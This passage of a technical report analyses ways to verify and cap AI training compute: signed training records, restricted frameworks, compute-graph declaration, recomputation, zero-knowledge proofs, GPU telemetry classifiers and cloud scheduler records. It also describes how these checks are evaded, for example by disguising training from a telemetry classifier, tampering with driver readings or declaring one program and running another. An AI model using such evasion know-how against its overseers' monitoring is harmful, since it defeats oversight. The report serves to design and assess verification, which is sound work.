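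For older GPUs, which have no confidential mode, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a method that keeps the model and optimizer state in a TEE on the CPU, sends the heavy arithmetic to an ordinary GPU and spot-checks the results. The method is meant to prove that training followed a privacy rule, but the same split between CPU and GPU could support other records.

The software described in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) needs no special hardware. Liu and Sharma are mainly concerned with scientific papers whose results nobody can afford to reproduce. Their software wraps the PyTorch or JAX training step and adds an entry to a signed chain at every update. The entry contains hashes of the data and the optimizer's state, and a fingerprint of the parameters before and after the update. To make the fingerprint, the software multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower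 matrix and hashes the result. Changing the weights without changing the fingerprint requires altering many numbers at once, so such a change is easier to catch when the software replays a random sample of steps.

With 1% of steps replayed, the system detected undeclared additions that Choi and colleagues' statistical test missed. Liu and Sharma tested the system on models of up to 2 billion parameters, and training took at most 1.19 times as long as without it. If the same ratio held for the example run, that run would take 31 days instead of 26.

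However, the signing key must still be kept from the developer. Liu and Sharma's formal proofs assume a cryptographically secure link between the training program and the part that signs. The version they timed instead uses a deliberately obscured program, which they assume the trainer cannot forge, copy or modify. They treat the trainer as controlling its own script, data, memory and storage, but an operator also controls the operating system and hardware. The assumption about the obscured program therefore looks weakest for the developers that compute thresholds target.

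| System | What makes the record hard to forge | Training tested | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AICert (Mithril Security) | Signature from the cloud provider's TPM | Fine-tuning only | No slowdown |
| Verifiable Compute (EQTY Lab) | Keys in the CPU and GPU | No model size given | 10% of compute |
| Proof of training data (Choi and colleagues) | Statistical tests and some retraining | 124 million parameters | 1.3%, plus retraining |
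| PAL\*M (Chantasantitam and colleagues) | Keys in the CPU and GPU | 124 million parameters | Up to 6% more time |
| Training Witnesses (Liu and Sharma) | Obscured signing program and replayed steps | 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time |

Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept a cost increase of 1–2% in typical circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% with high-level political support. By that standard, some of these systems are already affordable, but the largest model in the table's training tests was one-fiftieth the size of the model in the example.

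### Restricting what developers can write

With a signed record, developers can write any program, and the auditor has to work out what each one did. Developers could instead be required to use a fixed framework and reach the hardware only through its approved interfaces. The auditor would then examine the framework once, and again whenever it changes, instead of reading every training script. AICert already does this in part, since a fixed image runs the fine-tuning.

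Petrie and Aarne describe two ways a training framework could support oversight. It could restrict what developers can run by offering no interface for certain operations. For example, it could require them to declare all computations in advance, which would rule out loops whose length depends on the data. The framework could also allocate the chips itself, so that no job exceeded its permitted share.

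Built-in checks would instead use information that developers have to supply anyway. Developers would have to enter a model's architecture to create it, so its size or number of layers would be trivial to verify. In the example run, the framework would have the parameter count of 100 billion before training began and could count tokens as it served them. It could enforce a cap of 10^25 FLOP by stopping the run at 16.7 trillion tokens. The token count would be believable because the developer did not write the counter, provided that attestation showed the approved framework was running.

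Structural limits also avoid false alarms, since a program that breaks the rule can't be written. But developers have to fit their work to the framework, which could be a considerable burden in a field where people regularly invent new operations and training methods. Sparse mixture-of-experts models, for instance, send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, and the choice depends on the data. Petrie and Aarne note that a standard computation graph fixed in advance can't describe this routing. Allowing only such graphs would exclude an important family of models, while allowing exceptions would make the framework harder to check.

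Adapting PyTorch would be less disruptive than building a new framework, but its developers did not design it to be secure against its own users, and Petrie and Aarne warn that it may contain vulnerabilities. Ideally, the framework would also run on chips from several makers. Petrie and Aarne present this as a design option and offer no prototype.

### Running something else

Neither a signed record nor a restricted framework prevents anyone from using different software. A tenant can do so with ordinary permission to run programs on a rented machine, unless the cloud provider accepts only approved images. An operator can install any software, so the restriction is effective only if the driver, the firmware or another component outside the developer's control blocks work from unapproved software.

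It is easier to train a model elsewhere and produce no record than to forge an attested record, which would require defeating the TEE. Defeating the TEE is possible, and *OVIG* (2026), which proposes a way to audit training from its gradients, calls hardware attestation an "important but incomplete trust boundary".

A regulator could give developers a reason to use approved training software by requiring a valid record from it before they sell or deploy a model. A missing record would itself be a violation. This could work reasonably well for commercial products, which customers and regulators can see. It would do little about a model that a company or government keeps for internal use, since nobody outside would know that a record was missing.

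## Checks on compiled programs and recomputed results

A developer who avoids an approved framework still has to compile the training program into kernels before a GPU can run it. A check on the compiled program could therefore cover any framework, and it would examine a limited set of mathematical operations instead of a researcher's own code. The verifier would then need evidence that the chips carried out those operations, which it could get by repeating some of them or checking a cryptographic proof.

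### From graph to kernels

A compiler such as Google's XLA translates the program into a graph. Each node is an operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and each link is an array of numbers passed from one operation to the next. The compiler then simplifies the graph and generates kernels from it. It often merges several operations into one kernel, so the intermediate results never leave the chip. Developers also write some important kernels by hand, and the graph may represent each of these as a single node without describing the arithmetic inside.

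The graph is more useful to a verifier than the finished kernels, where the structure of the computation is harder to recognise. A verifier could use the graph to add up the FLOP in one training step (9.6 × 10^18 in the example run) and to look for the backward pass and parameter update that mark the work as training.

Two proposals build on these graphs. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting PyTorch or CUDA graphs (NVIDIA's format for a reusable sequence of GPU work), and list StableHLO, a graph format that the XLA compiler accepts, as another possible starting point. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes a converter that turns PyTorch or JAX code into a specification of one training step. Neither proposal puts its check inside a production compiler such as XLA, OpenAI's Triton or NVIDIA's own.

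A compiler would be a weak place for a check because it runs on the prover's machine, where the prover can replace it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' converter doesn't have to be trustworthy, because a mistake in it makes an honest developer's later proof fail without helping a dishonest developer.

### Declaring the computation

Petrie and Aarne call their approach compute-graph declaration. The developer describes the workload as a series of basic operations on blocks of data, including transfers between chips. Their auditable processor then checks that the description complies with the rule and matches what the chip does.

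In the static form, the developer hands over the whole graph before the run. For the example run, the checker could multiply the FLOP in one step by 940,000 steps and, if the total would exceed the cap, refuse the run before it uses any chip time. In the dynamic form, the developer declares each operation as the chip performs it, and the processor examines the growing log from time to time, for instance whenever the developer saves the weights. A dynamic check can stop a run at the cap but can't predict that the run will reach it.

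Static declaration works only if the sequence of operations doesn't depend on the data, so it fails for the mixture-of-experts models described earlier. A small router scores the model's specialised parts, or experts, using each token and the current weights, so nobody knows which experts will be chosen until the model runs. If every token goes to eight experts of equal size, the verifier can still calculate the total FLOP in advance. But it can't list which weights will process which tokens, so it has no complete graph to compare with the actual run.

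A developer could make the graph fixed by running every expert on every token and discarding most of the results. Kimi K2, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, has about 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token, so this would take roughly 30 times as much arithmetic. A dynamic declaration avoids this extra arithmetic because it records which experts the router chose.

Petrie and Aarne also mention a theoretical limit, Rice's theorem. It states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless the property holds for all programs or for none. This rules out a perfect training detector for arbitrary code, but not a detector for a restricted language. For example, a graph with a fixed number of operations and no open-ended loops always finishes, so a checker can count its operations. A checker could also reject every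 program it can't classify, though it would then reject some harmless ones. The theorem matters little for counting operations in a dynamic log, which lists what the chips have already done.

It can still be difficult to work out what those operations do together. Petrie and Aarne expect counting FLOP and linked chips to be fairly easy once the graph exists, and they estimate about 4 person-years of work for such basic checks. They estimate more than 10 for exploring harder checks, such as whether the chips are doing reinforcement learning or whether the developer ran evaluations properly. A language that can describe the workloads and a system to check each operation would take about another 20.

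The log itself could be very large. Petrie and Aarne assume that each chip runs 10 kernels a second and that each kernel takes 1 KB to describe. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, that gives

10 kernels per second × 1 KB × 100,000 chips = 1 GB per second.

A million chips would produce 10 GB of log data per second, faster than a solid-state drive can write, so no single device could keep a copy of the entire log.

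Ten kernels a second is probably too low. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B as having 126 layers, each of which needs seven large matrix multiplications outside attention (the part of the model that relates tokens to one another). The backward pass needs two more for each of those seven, so one forward and backward pass takes about 2,600, and a typical training step lasts around a second. But training repeats much the same sequence at every step, so the log should compress well. A rule on total compute needs much less data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a running FLOP tally for each of a million chips would take up about 30 MB.

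### Repeating part of the work

A verifier that trusts the chip to follow its instructions can confirm a declaration by reading the kernels as they arrive. For cases without that trust, Petrie and Aarne propose having the attached processor recompute a random portion of each operation and compare the results. An auditor could also repeat whole training steps later, on other hardware.

Random sampling keeps the number of checks small. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives the statistics in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 proposal for checks between rival states. If 300 random checks all pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the claims are false, however many claims there are. To be equally confident that fewer than 0.1% are false, it needs 3,000 checks. Repeating 300 steps of the example run would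 take the original cluster 12 minutes.

But the auditor can repeat a step directly only if the developer saved the model's state just before it. The example model's weights take up 200 GB at 16-bit precision, and the optimizer's state adds more. Saving the weights at every step would require about 190 petabytes. Saving them every 1,000 steps would reduce that to 190 terabytes, but the auditor would have to rerun the steps between the last save and the chosen step, and the 300 checks would take the cluster about four days in total. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest keeping a rolling window of recent steps, such as the last 100. In the example run, 100 steps take only four minutes, so the auditor would have to choose its samples almost immediately.

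### Why the same calculation can give two answers

The comparison is simplest if an honest repetition gives exactly the same numbers, and on a GPU it may not. A floating-point number keeps a limited number of digits, so the computer rounds after each addition, and the order of the additions affects the total. With three significant digits, for example:

(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,010.

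A large matrix multiplication consists of millions of long sums, which the GPU splits into parts and then combines. Adding the parts in a different order can change the rounding, so an honest recomputation may not match the original exactly. The differences are usually tiny, but a verifier that tolerates them gives a cheater some room to hide changes. In training, each step starts from the result of the previous one, so small differences can grow.

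Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, traces what determines the order of additions. The chip's circuits fix it within the smallest blocks of a matrix multiplication. Above that level, the software chooses a kernel based on the array sizes, number format and library version, and it makes the same choice under the same conditions. The order is unpredictable only with atomic additions, where parallel parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

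Two common features of the stack make the conditions harder to reproduce. Autotuning times several kernels and keeps the fastest, which may differ between runs. NVIDIA's matrix multiplication library, cuBLAS, is closed-source, so a verifier can't look up the order of additions in its code. Cankaya found that major updates to such libraries changed a model's internal values by 1–5%.

### Is determinism normal or a burden?

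A commenter on Cankaya's post argued that making all training exactly repeatable would be a "stack-wide re-engineering nightmare", because the framework, libraries, communication between chips, autotuning, custom kernels and data pipeline would all have to behave identically, and any update could silently break one of them. The commenter expected developers to respond by moving serious work to unmonitored hardware. Cankaya replied that determinism is the norm under fixed conditions, at least for inference, and that a verifier needs to know little beyond the order of the additions.

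The experiments on inference support Cankaya, who ran standard inference software with no special settings on models from several developers. Repeated runs matched to the last bit when the GPU type, software, number format, batch size and division of work between chips were the same. Results also matched between two A100s from different cloud companies. The exceptions were some models with compressed integer weights, where Cankaya traced the differences to kernels that used atomic additions. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary CPU and reproduces the exact output of four types of NVIDIA GPU, mostly for single blocks of a 4-billion-parameter model but also for one complete pass. The developer would only have to record one extra number per pass, the batch size.

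Making results independent of the batch size adds more overhead. According to Cankaya, Thinking Machines Lab's special kernels for this reduced throughput by about 20%, while DeepSeek reports minimal overhead with its own. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) instead replaces floating-point numbers with integers, whose sum is the same in any order. Its results are identical on CPUs and GPUs, but it covers only inference. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that no current frontier model is pretrained entirely in 8-bit integers.

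The commenter conceded the point about inference but not about training, where determinism isn't the default and each step depends on the state left by the previous step. Cankaya had tested only inference and agreed that it probably makes sense to start there.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s, with and without deterministic settings. Determinism slowed training by 1.6% with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% with 4,096 and 8.2% with 8,192. Most of the slowdown came from the backward pass of attention, where the deterministic kernel itself is 23–82% slower than the nondeterministic one.

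That overhead is moderate, but the test used a single server and a fairly simple way of dividing the work. Developers of larger models often also split each layer's calculations across several chips (tensor parallelism). The deterministic settings that worked for this reduced communication bandwidth by 64% or 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think even the better setting could make each step 6–10% longer, though much less if the chips can communicate and calculate at the same time. They propose a custom kernel to remove this slowdown but haven't built it. On this evidence, "nightmare" looks too strong for a conventional model on one server. The overhead on a frontier cluster is still unknown.

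### When the results differ

An auditor who gets a different result still has to establish who is right. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a form of refereed recomputation. A client who suspects cheating asks an auditor to train the model again. The trainer and the auditor then search for the step where their results first diverge. If they compare results at the midpoint of the run and keep halving the disputed part, they can find that step among the example run's 940,000 in 20 comparisons. A referee then needs to examine only that step. But the auditor must first repeat the training, which takes 6.25 million chip-hours for the example run, so the method is better suited to small models and fine-tuning.

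A mismatch may also come from a hardware fault. Chips occasionally produce a wrong number without any error message. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the rate at one event per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, so the example run would contain about 60 to 600 of them. If each affected a different step, an auditor who checked 300 random steps of an honest run would have a 2–18% chance of finding at least one. A verifier therefore can't treat every mismatch as cheating, but a cheater could try to pass off a deliberate change as a fault. The commenter on Cankaya's post considered false alarms a bigger problem than capturing the evidence. Cankaya's draft calls for an agreed procedure for investigating mismatches but doesn't specify one.

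### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Recomputation normally exposes the developer's weights, data and code to whoever repeats the work. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this. The prover expresses the calculation as a very large set of equations and produces a short proof that its secret numbers satisfy them all. The verifier can check the proof quickly without learning the numbers. But producing the proof takes far more computation than the original calculation.

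Training is much harder to prove than inference because it runs for a long time, carries its state from step to step and often involves randomness (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026). *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares several earlier systems for proving training. The largest model among them is an image-recognition network with 10.1 million parameters, for which a system called Kaizen needs 882 seconds per training step. At that rate, proving the example run's 940,000 steps one after another would take 26 years, and the example model is about 10,000 times larger than this network. Another system, zkDL, is much faster, taking under a second per step for a network of about 10 million parameters, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025).

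The largest model with a proved training step has 13 billion parameters if the step trains only a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, compared with a few tens of millions at most if it updates the whole model. *VeriLoRA* (2025), which covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the update, reached the 13-billion-parameter model at about 250 seconds per step, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) takes 17 to 31 seconds per step, depending on how many weights the developer adds.

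Liang and colleagues propose proving a finished model's loss instead of proving how it was trained. The developer hands over a commitment to the weights, the auditor then picks some test text, and the developer proves the model's loss on that text. They estimate that proving would take about 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, based on separate benchmarks of its main operations. This could help with rules on evaluations, since the developer can't adapt the model to the test after seeing it. The proof doesn't show how much compute or which data went into the model.

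Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues are more ambitious. They believe a deployable proof of concept for frontier pretraining is about 36 months away (mid-2029) and would add only a single-digit percentage to the cost of training. They cite an earlier estimate by Baker and colleagues that put the overhead at about 500,000 times.

Most of the saving comes from proving only random samples. Before training, the developer publishes a commitment to the data, the starting weights and the specification of a training step. During the run, the GPUs hash six arrays per layer at every step, and independent devices hash the traffic between servers. The auditor later picks a step and some entries in its arrays. The developer repeats the step and proves that the chosen entries follow from the committed ones, including the GPU's rounding. By checking 4,605 entries per array, the auditor would almost certainly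 notice if 1% of an array's entries were wrong. Proving a full training step of Llama 3.1 405B this way would still take an estimated seven hours on 1,024 GPUs, so the auditor would mostly ask for proofs of much smaller pieces.

A compute cap needs fewer checks than a general audit. If the developer trained on α times as much data as it declared, some steps would use text that is missing from the committed dataset. The chance of catching this with *Q* random checks is

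1 − α^(−*Q*).

The hypothetical developer in the previous section declared 15 trillion tokens but trained on 17 trillion. That makes α about 1.13, and 37 checks would give a 99% chance of exposing the discrepancy.

The paper's evidence is weaker than its title suggests, and a timeline of thirty-six months looks optimistic. The slowdown from determinism has been measured, but most figures for the overhead of generating proofs are estimates, and the paper lists 13 open problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass of a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use, which nobody has yet done. The first target is a model with 1 million parameters, and failure there would mean redesigning the protocol. The design also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres, all of which are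 important in frontier development.

### Declaring one program and running another

A declaration binds the developer only if something confirms that the declared kernels are the ones that ran. Otherwise, a tenant or an operator can declare one graph and run another. An operator can also replace any host software that collects the declarations.

Recomputation and zero-knowledge proofs can expose a declared result that doesn't follow from the declared inputs, but, like attestation, they don't detect undeclared work. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that a developer who supplies all the commitments could invent a consistent record of a computation that never took place there. They rely on the independent network devices to prevent this, but those devices can't observe traffic between chips inside one server.

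To link a declaration to a particular chip, a checker must observe either the data moving in and out of the chip or the kernels being sent to it. Kernels normally reach the GPU through the driver.

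## Checks in the GPU driver

The driver loads kernels onto the GPU for every framework, so it could log each kernel and let a verifier compare the log with the developer's declaration. The log would be large and would expose much of how the model works. Published experiments at this layer mostly use telemetry, a far smaller set of readings of the GPU's condition, such as its temperature. Data centres already collect telemetry to find overheating or faulty chips. It can also be used to recognise training quite reliably, as long as nobody tampers with it.

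### What the driver reports

NVIDIA's Linux driver comes with the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), which monitoring programs on the machine can query. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* lists utilisation, memory, temperature, power, clock speeds and running processes among the data NVML reports. Programs can also use NVML to change some GPU settings, such as the power limit.

Most of these readings are a single number for the whole chip. A GPU in the example run performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, and a program that checks its power draw once a second gets one figure in watts for all of them. Nobody could reconstruct a sentence of the training text or any of the model's parameters from that figure. The readings reveal some business information, such as how busy the developer's chips are and how much memory its programs use, but most developers would probably rather share these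 readings than their training code.

This coarseness also makes NVML a poor FLOP counter. Its utilisation figure is the share of time in which the GPU was running at least one kernel, however efficiently. That figure could be near 100% whether the chips ran at 40% of their peak rate or at the 36% implied by the false token count in the earlier example, so it wouldn't reveal the 2 trillion hidden tokens.

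Its power readings have gaps too. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) tested more than 70 GPUs and found that on the A100 and H100 the built-in sensor samples power during only 25% of the running time. The readings are also typically averages, although NVIDIA added instantaneous ones in a May 2023 driver update, according to *PowerSensor3* (2025). These gaps are a problem for measuring energy exactly, but less of one for looking for patterns.

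### Recognising training from nine readings

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built such a program and then tried hard to fool it. They recorded nine NVML readings once a second: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power draw, temperature, processor-core and memory clock speeds, and data sent and received over the link to the host computer. Collecting these readings doesn't measurably slow the GPU.

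The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, totaling about 117 GPU-hours. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. In nearly half of the training runs (421), they tried to make training look like something else.

The program divides each recording into short windows, usually of 30 seconds, and calculates 166 statistics for each, such as the average power, how regularly the power rises and falls, and how memory use changes. A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer, then classifies each window as training or not.

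Rahman and Tajdari attribute part of the result to energy use. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much energy as inference on it because of the backward pass, and no disguise can avoid this while the model is still learning. But NVML doesn't report how many tokens the GPU processed, so a GPU running inference on three times as many tokens could use as much energy as one training a model. The ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic, a standard measure of how a program uses a chip, is also ambiguous. In 101 of the 286 inference configurations they tried on an H100, it was in the range typical of training. The classifier therefore can't rely on a single snapshot and has to use how the readings change over time.

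Over the whole collection, the classifier labelled 98.2% of the 30-second windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Accuracy barely dropped with 5-second windows, so it could raise an alarm almost immediately. It also worked on unfamiliar hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight of the GPU models and tested it on the ninth, its accuracy was above 99% whichever model they left out.

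To check NVML's power readings, the researchers plugged a desktop computer into a smart plug that measured its consumption independently. During ordinary work, the changes in power measured by the plug and NVML matched closely. The computer had a consumer GPU, so the test doesn't show how accurate the readings are on an A100 or H100.

### Training in disguise

The harder test had five rounds. In each, Rahman and Tajdari designed disguises to fool the current classifier and then retrained it on them. They ended up with 20 families of disguises. To estimate how the classifier would handle an uncatalogued family, they left one family out of the training data and tested the classifier on it.

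| Disguise | Families | Detected by a classifier that had seen no disguises | Detected by a classifier that had seen other disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on one GPU | 14 | 0–100% | 59–100% |
| Training on several GPUs | 4 | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
| Designed with knowledge of the classifier | 2 | Not tested | 43–87% |

The classifier detected an average of 92.2% of new disguises across all 20 families, and it always detected disguises it had trained on.

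The result for several GPUs is the most relevant to compute thresholds, because a frontier training run needs thousands of them. GPUs that train a model together constantly exchange data, which is an extra sign of training that the classifier can recognise and an evader has to hide. But the largest machine Rahman and Tajdari tested had eight GPUs, and the largest model they trained on it had 70 billion parameters. They expect training on bigger clusters to remain distinctive, which seems likely, but they haven't tested it.

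In the last round, the evader could study the classifier's internals, and the most successful disguise evaded the existing classifier 94% of the time. Retraining on similar disguises raised detection to the 43–87% in the table. Rahman and Tajdari treat this as a disaster scenario, equivalent to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. That seems fair for domestic regulation. Under a treaty between rivals, though, a government would be very unlikely to let secret foreign software run in its AI data centres and would probably insist on examining the classifier first. Detection rates of 43–87% would then be normal.

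Disguises also slow training. Rahman and Tajdari argue that this makes them uneconomic at frontier scale, but leave measuring the slowdown from the hardest disguises to future work. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used an external power probe and found that four similar disguises reduced training speed by 28–69%. At those speeds, the example run would take 36 to 85 days instead of 26. That delay might be unacceptable to a company racing its competitors but acceptable to a government that badly wanted the model.

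### What the tests left out

None of the 867 training runs is identified as reinforcement learning, which is a serious gap for frontier models. Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into generating the model's attempts at tasks. This is inference, and developers can run it on separate chips from the ones that update the model. If 8,000 of 10,000 chips generate attempts and the other 2,000 update the model, a perfect training detector would flag only the 2,000, and a verifier who counted flagged chips would underestimate the size of the run by a factor of five. If the same chips alternate between the two jobs, the detector's result would probably depend on how long each phase lasts.

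The tests also left out inference for many users at once, which is the main alternative to training in a commercial AI data centre. The false-positive rate in practice might therefore be higher or lower than 3.06%. Rahman and Tajdari tried only disguises written in PyTorch, and an evader who wrote custom kernels would have more control over the readings. They did not test chips from other companies, such as Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium, or AMD's and Huawei's GPUs.

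### False alarms in a large data centre

Even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms if few chips are training. Suppose that 100 of a data centre's 10,000 chips are covertly training a model and the other 9,900 are doing permitted work. One check of every chip would give

0.989 × 100 ≈ 99 true alarms and 0.0306 × 9,900 ≈ 303 false alarms.

In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, 97.4% of the alarms were correct, but more than half of their data came from training runs. A verifier looking for rare violations can't expect such a high share, and three in four of its alarms would be false.

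The verifier could check each chip 2,880 times a day with 30-second windows. If it treated every alarm separately, it would have to handle about 870,000 false ones a day, so it would need to combine them. If the errors were independent, acting only on three alarms in a row would still catch 97 of the 100 covert chips and leave an average of 0.3 false alarms among the rest. But the errors are probably not independent, because a permitted program that resembles training in one window is likely to resemble it in the next. Someone would have to investigate that program and add it to the classifier's training data.

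The problem is smaller for runs large enough to reach a legal threshold. At the example's rate, 100 chips would need about eight years to reach 10^25 FLOP, while 800 chips could do it in a year. If 800 of the 10,000 chips were training, one check would give 791 true alarms and 282 false ones. Chips training the same model also work at the same time, so a verifier that knew which chips shared a job could look for jobs in which nearly every chip was flagged.

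The classifier outputs a probability, so its users can choose the threshold for flagging a workload. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator searching for covert training to accept more false alarms than a cloud provider, which would not want to accuse its own customers.

### Who controls the readings

All of these figures depend on the readings being genuine. NVML runs on the host computer, so an operator with administrator access can change what the verifier receives. Gargiulo and Kulp consider this the main weakness of on-chip telemetry and point out that improving the classifier does not fix it.

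A tenant that rents a whole virtual machine and runs the driver controls the NVML readings much as an operator would, so the cloud provider needs another source of information. Rahman and Tajdari assume a tenant that controls its own programs but not the host's operating system, in which case the provider can trust the readings it takes.

For an operator, Rahman and Tajdari list three hardware protections that a working system would need in addition to the classifier:

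1. A tamper-resistant path for the readings, so that software on the host can't alter them after they leave the chip.
2. An authenticated channel to the verifier, with hardware signatures and fresh random numbers as in remote attestation.
3. Secure boot for the monitoring software, so that the operator can't replace the classifier with a more lenient version.

Remote attestation already provides much of what secure boot for the monitoring software would need, and NVIDIA's GPUs have keys that could in principle sign readings. The protected path is the largest missing part. Kimpson, Baker and Graham write in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that tamper-resistant read paths and attested monitoring firmware "do not yet exist". The chip vendor signs the firmware, so it would have to build them.

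If the classifier runs on the prover's machines, the prover has a copy of it, which would have to stay encrypted to remain secret. If an attack exposed the classifier, the prover would be in the same position as the evader in the final round of the tests.

Some researchers try to do without these readings. Gargiulo and Kulp measure power from outside the chip, while Monfared and colleagues give the GPU timed challenges, whose results can be informative even if neither the host nor the chip is trustworthy.

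### Profiling individual kernels

More detailed measurements can reveal more about the model, but they slow the GPU down. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses Nsight Compute, an NVIDIA tool that programmers normally use to study the performance of individual kernels. The tool reads counters inside the GPU that record, for example, how much arithmetic a kernel performed and how many bytes it loaded.

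*Wave* checks claims about a model's size during inference, but it doesn't detect training. It relies on the fact that a model's dimensions determine how much arithmetic and memory traffic each matrix multiplication needs. Its code repository covers confirming that a cloud service runs a model at least as large as promised and detecting a model larger than a permitted maximum. Xu and colleagues tested it with size limits 25% below and 25% above the model's real size. *Wave* could help enforce a rule on model size without exposing the weights.

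Nsight Compute greatly slows the programs it profiles because NVIDIA designed it for debugging rather than continuous use. Rahman and Tajdari put the extra running time at 1,200–5,300%. Profiling the entire example run would extend it from 26 days to between 11 months and nearly four years. Profiling one step in 1,000 would add only 1.2–5.3% on average, but the profiler runs on the operator's machines, so the operator would know which steps it covered.

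Such checks could run with much less overhead if the vendor built them into the chip. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a GPU design that uses its own counters to confirm that kernels behave as expected, with an average slowdown of 4.6%. The design is meant to protect users from attacks that interfere with a computation, but the same idea might help a verifier confirm that a declared kernel is the one that ran. Existing GPUs don't have these checks, and full confidential mode switches their performance counters off.

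### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA already gathers telemetry from customers who agree to share it. Its free Fleet Intelligence service, which became generally available in May 2026 according to Converge Digest, monitors the health of data-centre GPUs. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each machine. The agent streams readings to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs, where customers can view the results. NVIDIA describes the agent as read-only and has published its source code, so customers can check what it collects.

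NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists counterparts of all nine readings in Rahman and Tajdari's experiments. The agent also records the total energy each GPU has used, the data it exchanges with other GPUs, and how busy its tensor cores (the circuits that do most of the matrix multiplication in AI) are. Rahman and Tajdari expect the tensor-core and communication readings to provide additional evidence of training. None of this is model content, but some of it identifies the customer's equipment. For example, the agent records each GPU's serial number, which would help a verifier count chips, and the machine's public internet address, which gives a rough location. The location is relevant to proposed US laws about verifying where exported chips are.

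The service is optional. NVIDIA announced it as "opt-in, customer-installed" and said that its GPUs have no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. Customers can also run the agent in an offline mode that writes its data to local files (NVIDIA, 2026).

Fleet Intelligence uses remote attestation to check each GPU's integrity daily, but only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. It monitors Hopper chips, such as the H100, without attestation. Even for the newer chips, NVIDIA doesn't describe a hardware signature for the power and utilisation readings, which pass through software on the customer's machine.

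A government could therefore quickly receive telemetry from very large numbers of chips by ordering operators to enrol, without first designing a collection system. This would probably work well for honest operators and for finding mistakes, but a dishonest operator could still interfere with the readings. The data would also go to NVIDIA, which a rival government is unlikely to accept as a neutral recipient.

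### The limit on cryptocurrency mining

NVIDIA has also used its driver to recognise one kind of work and slow it down. In February 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards intended for gamers, the company announced that its new GeForce RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. The limit relied on the driver, the firmware and the chip working together.

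In March, NVIDIA confirmed that it had mistakenly released a developer version of the driver that removed the limit in some configurations. It still extended the limit to new versions of three other cards in May. A year later, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full mining speed on most of the limited cards. Ethereum abandoned mining in September 2022, which left the limit with little purpose.

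The episode showed that a vendor could recognise a workload on a mass-market product and slow it down without inspecting customers' files. The limit didn't have to be perfect, since NVIDIA only needed to make the cards less attractive to miners, and it may have managed that for a while. But the limit first failed because of NVIDIA's own mistake, and the people trying to defeat it had far fewer resources than a state.

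Mining was also easier to limit than training, because Ethereum's network accepted only the results of one specific calculation, which miners had little freedom to change. A developer can rearrange a training run in many ways and still end up with a useful model, so a limit on training would have to recognise a much more varied activity, and its mistakes would be more expensive.

Rahman and Tajdari suggest combining their classifier with hardware that restricts particular applications, so that detection would trigger enforcement automatically. In the data centre with 100 covert chips, a system that acted on a single check would slow 99 of them, along with 303 chips doing permitted work. Large AI jobs often have to wait for their slowest chip, so the disruption could spread well beyond those 303.

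## Checks in the cluster scheduler and at the cloud provider

Unlike the driver, the scheduler covers the whole cluster. Its main figures are the number of chips and the hours used, which are recorded largely for billing. In a rented data centre, the cloud provider keeps these records, so the developer can't rewrite them. These records are probably the best evidence available today about a tenant's training run, although they show the size of a job much better than its content.

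### What a scheduler records

To start a job in Slurm, a user states how many machines and GPUs the job needs and for how long. Slurm reserves the machines and records the user's name, the account that pays, which machines were used, the number of GPUs, and the start and end times. Anyone who knows how the cluster is wired can tell from the list of machines whether the job's chips shared a fast network. Kubernetes works similarly, assigning each program to machines with enough free GPUs.

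The scheduler records the number of chips and hours itself, because it allocates the machines. The job's name and labels come from the user, and neither program checks them. If a user labelled the example run "climate model", the scheduler would still allocate the same 10,000 chips.

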